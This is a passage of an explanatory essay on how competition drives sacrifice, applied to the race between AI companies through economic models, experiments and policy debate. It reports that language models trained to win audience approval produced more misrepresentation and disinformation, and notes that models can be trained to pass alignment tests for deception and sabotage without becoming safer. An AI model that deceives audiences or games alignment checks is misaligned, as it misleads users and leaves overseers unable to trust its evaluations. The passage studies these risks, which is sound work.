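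Finally, sacrifice can grow with the stakes. If a bigger prize makes everyone sacrifice twice as much, the differences in how much they sacrifice also double, and sacrifice's share of the lead rises from half to 80%. But if everyone adds the same amount, the share doesn't change and nobody gains an advantage from the extra sacrifice. Rule 4 is a warning about this kind of waste.

### Destroying value to prove loyalty

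People may also give things up when doing so doesn't improve their performance. Mowshowitz's example is a factory manager who can choose between two policies that cost the same, one of which will probably poison the local water supply. He chooses the harmful one because protecting the water might make his superiors suspect that he cares about it, and they want allies who care only about the quarterly figures. Mowshowitz calls the underlying problem motive ambiguity, because observers can't be sure why someone took a good action.

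On a smaller scale, someone might take their spouse to a restaurant that only the spouse likes, instead of one they both love, to prove that the evening is for the spouse. People in these cases choose the loss because of what it signals, whereas in an ordinary trade-off they accept a loss to get something else they want.

Mowshowitz made a sweeping version of this claim at the start of the sequence. He wrote that giving up everything of value is almost never more efficient, and that people do it so that others will notice. He said he couldn't yet justify this. At the end of the sequence, he still couldn't explain it "without sounding crazy", and he later said he owed readers the explanation.

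One LessWrong reviewer thought that people rarely destroy things purely to show loyalty, because the destruction has to be a convincing sign of loyalty and can just as easily look like incompetence. The group must also have little empathy and no effective rules against such behaviour. Trade-offs, mistakes and bad luck more often explain harmful decisions. The reviewer accepted that people who destroyed things to show loyalty would probably invent a cover story, which would make the behaviour hard for outsiders to detect.

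A second reviewer doubted another of Mowshowitz's examples, in which a start-up founder deliberately writes bad software to show investors that he cares only about growth. Investors who knew about the software might expect it to hurt growth. The reviewer also pointed out that some of the examples are ordinary costly signals, such as a rich man overpaying for a scarf, and that the worrying ones are those that harm other people. Both reviewers have a good case. The behaviour is possible, but Mowshowitz gives no evidence of how common it is.

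### Testimony from managers and their families

The evidence about corporate life is also thin. It consists of Jackall's interviews from the 1980s, Mowshowitz's own dealings with large companies, and what other people have told him. When a commenter asked about one of his claims, he said that nothing in the sequence was based on studies, and that he didn't know how anyone would do one.

Several commenters described something milder. One commenter's father, a middle manager at a Fortune 500 company, worked fewer hours than the commenter did in a non-management job. The father refused when the company asked him to relocate, and he later got a promotion anyway. Another commenter, after 15 years at a very large technology company, had seen hints of what Jackall describes but nothing as extreme.

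A third said the picture matched his wife's experience as a senior manager at a large non-profit. Her employer expected people to answer calls at all hours as they moved up. A vice-president there had apparently invented a programme that raised a thousandth of the projected revenue. The organisation fell about 25% short of its total revenue target, but the vice-president kept the job.

Mowshowitz replied that the problem takes over only in organisations with many layers of management. He first wrote that Jackall's companies had at least 25 layers, until a commenter pointed out that these were pay grades. He also argued that his readers are a poor sample, because people who dislike such workplaces avoid them, people trapped in one have no time for a book-length series of posts, and readers who disagree are the most likely to comment.

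These are fair points about the sample. But he added that people inside such organisations often don't notice what is happening to them. If so, a manager who reports a happy career is no evidence against the theory, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

Another commenter suggested that the main cause is how hard it is to measure a manager's work, and that competition matters less. Mowshowitz agreed that measurement is a big factor. In the calculation above, the two explanations work together, because merit that nobody can measure can't raise anyone's score.

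The two explanations make different predictions about jobs that are fiercely competitive but easy to measure, such as sales and finance. If competition is the main cause, people in these jobs should have to give up as much of themselves as Jackall's managers do. If the main cause is the difficulty of measuring performance, good results should give them some freedom. One commenter noticed that eccentric managers are common in both fields, which is weak evidence for the second explanation.

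Some readers took the sequence as an argument against competition in general. One objected that restaurants compete intensely but rarely develop this kind of office politics, because a business that wastes money on politics will lose to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz answered that he had never proposed less competition between companies. He thinks the harmful competition is between managers inside a company.

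## The argument applied to the race between AI companies

Mowshowitz's 2019 post does not mention AI companies. He now writes mostly about AI, but little writing about AI seems to build on the post. People who worry about an AI race draw instead on the wider argument about competition and sacrifice, often through Alexander's essay on Moloch.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so those willing to discard safety may be the first to reach superintelligence. In this version of the argument, the companies are the contestants, speed or capability is the score, and safety work is what they can sacrifice.

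Some safety work is not at risk, because it helps a company win. Few people would pay for a coding assistant that deletes their files, for example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. Its evidence includes reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition also threatens work that delays a release more than work that only costs money. One LessWrong commenter thought that the people building new models would mind a postponed release much more than losing 5% of their computing power to safety research.

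### A higher average, no designer and a shared loss

Fang and Noe's contestants can't raise their average score by gambling, but a company that skips six weeks of testing can release its model six weeks earlier, so the ceiling on winner quality doesn't apply to the AI race. Alexander's fish farmers are a better comparison, because if every company skips the same tests, their order stays the same and all their models are released without them.

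Fang and Noe's advice is also meant for someone designing a contest, and nobody designs the AI race to find the best company. Customers, investors and governments reward different things, and the company that is best at building powerful AI may not be the best at making it safe.

The losses are different too, because an AI disaster could harm rival companies and billions of people who never entered the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit all rivals equally doesn't affect their decisions, since holding back doesn't protect a company from a disaster that someone else causes. But this is only true if the company's own choices don't affect the risk, and the least careful company can reduce it for everyone by taking more care.

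Contest theory's idea that contestants who are behind take more risks might still apply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced each other. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

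Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 players, the clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When an opponent made an unsafe choice, the odds that the player would make one in the next round rose by about 80%.

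The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, each step behind was estimated to lower the odds of an unsafe choice.

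### Racing for a prize that is no longer worth winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of the AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows when teams have more information, which fits Mowshowitz's rule that contestants shouldn't know too much.

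*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds the structure of the market. In its model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. A catastrophe hits every company, including any that dropped out of the race.

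When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company spends a larger share on speed because it has more rivals to outpace. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though the risk is so high that the winner should expect to be worse off for building AGI.

To see why, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it if all goes well and nothing to the others, and that every company loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. These numbers are not from the paper.

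| Risk of catastrophe | Average result of building AGI first | Average result if a rival builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +45 | −50 |
| 10% | −10 | −100 |

At a 10% risk, every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if someone is going to build it, a company would rather lose 10 than 100, so it stays in the race. This resembles what Mowshowitz calls super-perfect competition. A company that stops racing still faces the danger. Dziuda and her co-authors told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, that this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

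The critical number also determines whether extra resources help. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each company can work on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

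The model's case for fewer companies assumes that the industry's total resources stay the same, so it describes a merger better than the arrival of a new company with its own money. Companies can also make the race safer without merging if one convincingly commits to moving more slowly and the others slow down in response. A cautious public project could have a similar effect.

### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

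*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, gives nearly the opposite answer. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but nobody knows how loose they can be before they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses. A more careful developer can therefore loosen its restrictions to that level without adding to the risk, so all of them end up equally careless. How careless they are depends on the developer that most wants to win.

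A single developer has nobody to beat and is the most careful. With two, a small relaxation can easily decide who wins. With ten, it is less likely to make a difference, so there is less reason to risk a catastrophe for it. In the safest equilibrium, developers loosen their restrictions until a further 1% loosening would cut the chance of survival by at least

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) per cent.

N is the number of developers, and α measures how strongly a technical advantage decides the winner. π is the value of winning to the developer most eager to win, divided by the harm a catastrophe would do to it. The table gives the results for α = 1. A higher figure means developers accept more danger.

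| Developers | Winning is worth a tenth of the cost of catastrophe | Winning is worth the same | Winning is worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.450 |

Two developers are the most dangerous number only if the value of winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe. That seems likely if the catastrophe is human extinction. But an executive who thinks of the catastrophe as the failure of a company might think winning is worth more than that loss, and if the prize is large enough, four developers are more dangerous than two.

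The two models reach different conclusions partly because they assume different downsides to being careful. In the 2026 model, safety uses resources that could have gone into speed. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions take no resources to impose but make the product weaker. Without knowing which model is closer to the truth, a government can't assume that reducing the number of AI companies would make the race safer.

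### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win approval. The models sold products, campaigned for political candidates and wrote social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

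They compared the trained and untrained models on new items and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for harmful content. The table shows some of the results for the version with the comments.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Messages with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
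| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. Across both models and all five types of problem, only disinformation in Llama's social media posts became less common. The other problems increased even though the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, and these readers preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

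This is evidence of sacrifice, because the score didn't include accuracy and training for the score usually reduced accuracy. But the models didn't always gain much in return. Qwen misrepresented products 40% more often and won barely half of its sales contests, while Llama became more popular on social media as its disinformation fell. Every contest had exactly two messages, so the experiment can't show whether fiercer competition would make the problem worse.

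### Publishing the best of many private versions

AI companies have also gambled on their scores in a way that involves no obvious sacrifice of safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before the release of Llama 4.

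If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, some of the top scorer's lead would be real.

This is gambling on variance, but on better terms than Fang and Noe's contestants get. A company that can hide its low scores raises its average published score, so its gamble is better than fair. Singh and colleagues recommend making every score permanent and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Low scores would then count against the company.

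They also found a more familiar case of Goodhart's law. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, so they had more opportunity to train for the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say Cohere tested private versions only for the study.

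### Changing the score, the rules or the number of companies

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made AI safer. The pressure to release new models gave companies a strong reason to build better tools for checking them. One example is Petri, an AI system that puts other models through realistic scenarios and tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A second model scores the results. Anthropic's misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made progress.

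Rinehart is in effect describing a change in what companies are scored on. If companies can measure alignment and customers care about it, a company no longer wins by neglecting it. His evidence shows that alignment improved while companies were competing, but it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. He calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it was competing in the same market. A company can also train its models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer in other situations. Rinehart himself doubts that the trend is guaranteed to continue as models become more capable.

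The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident that better measurement would be enough. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, he distinguished two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay conflates. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race, and all sides would welcome an agreement to stop. In the second, good values are a handicap. His example is a race to colonise space against "locusts", which only want to consume resources as fast as possible. Anyone who wants to save some resources for another purpose may fall behind, and the locusts have no interest in a deal.

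Carlsmith is writing about the very distant future, but his distinction also applies to companies. An agreement can help companies that would all prefer a slower race. A company that doesn't care about safety would have to be forced to comply, and Carlsmith worries about how much control it might take to restrain competitors like that.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use a model of two companies to examine why. Each company decides when to stop development permanently, and the danger of a disaster ends only when both have stopped. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of risk. If they find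 out slowly enough, they may race until a disaster happens.

Distrust can have the same effect. If each company thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, neither will stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust a small improvement can backfire, because it gives each company more reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If they all had to wait, none would fall behind by spending that time on safety. The evaluators could provide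 the fast monitoring that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Neither the wait nor the evaluators would restrain a competitor beyond the law's reach.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that established companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by keeping out new rivals. Bueno de Mesquita had already told UChicago Harris that companies may have a selfish reason to want common rules, because such rules relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up. So the plan could benefit Anthropic and still make the race safer.

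If the rules reduced the number of competitors, the effect on safety would be uncertain. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that having fewer competitors could improve safety, while Polborn's earlier model suggests that it could reduce safety, particularly if only two companies were left. Amodei's rules are aimed at the leading companies, so a small start-up could avoid them until it became good enough to compete with Anthropic.
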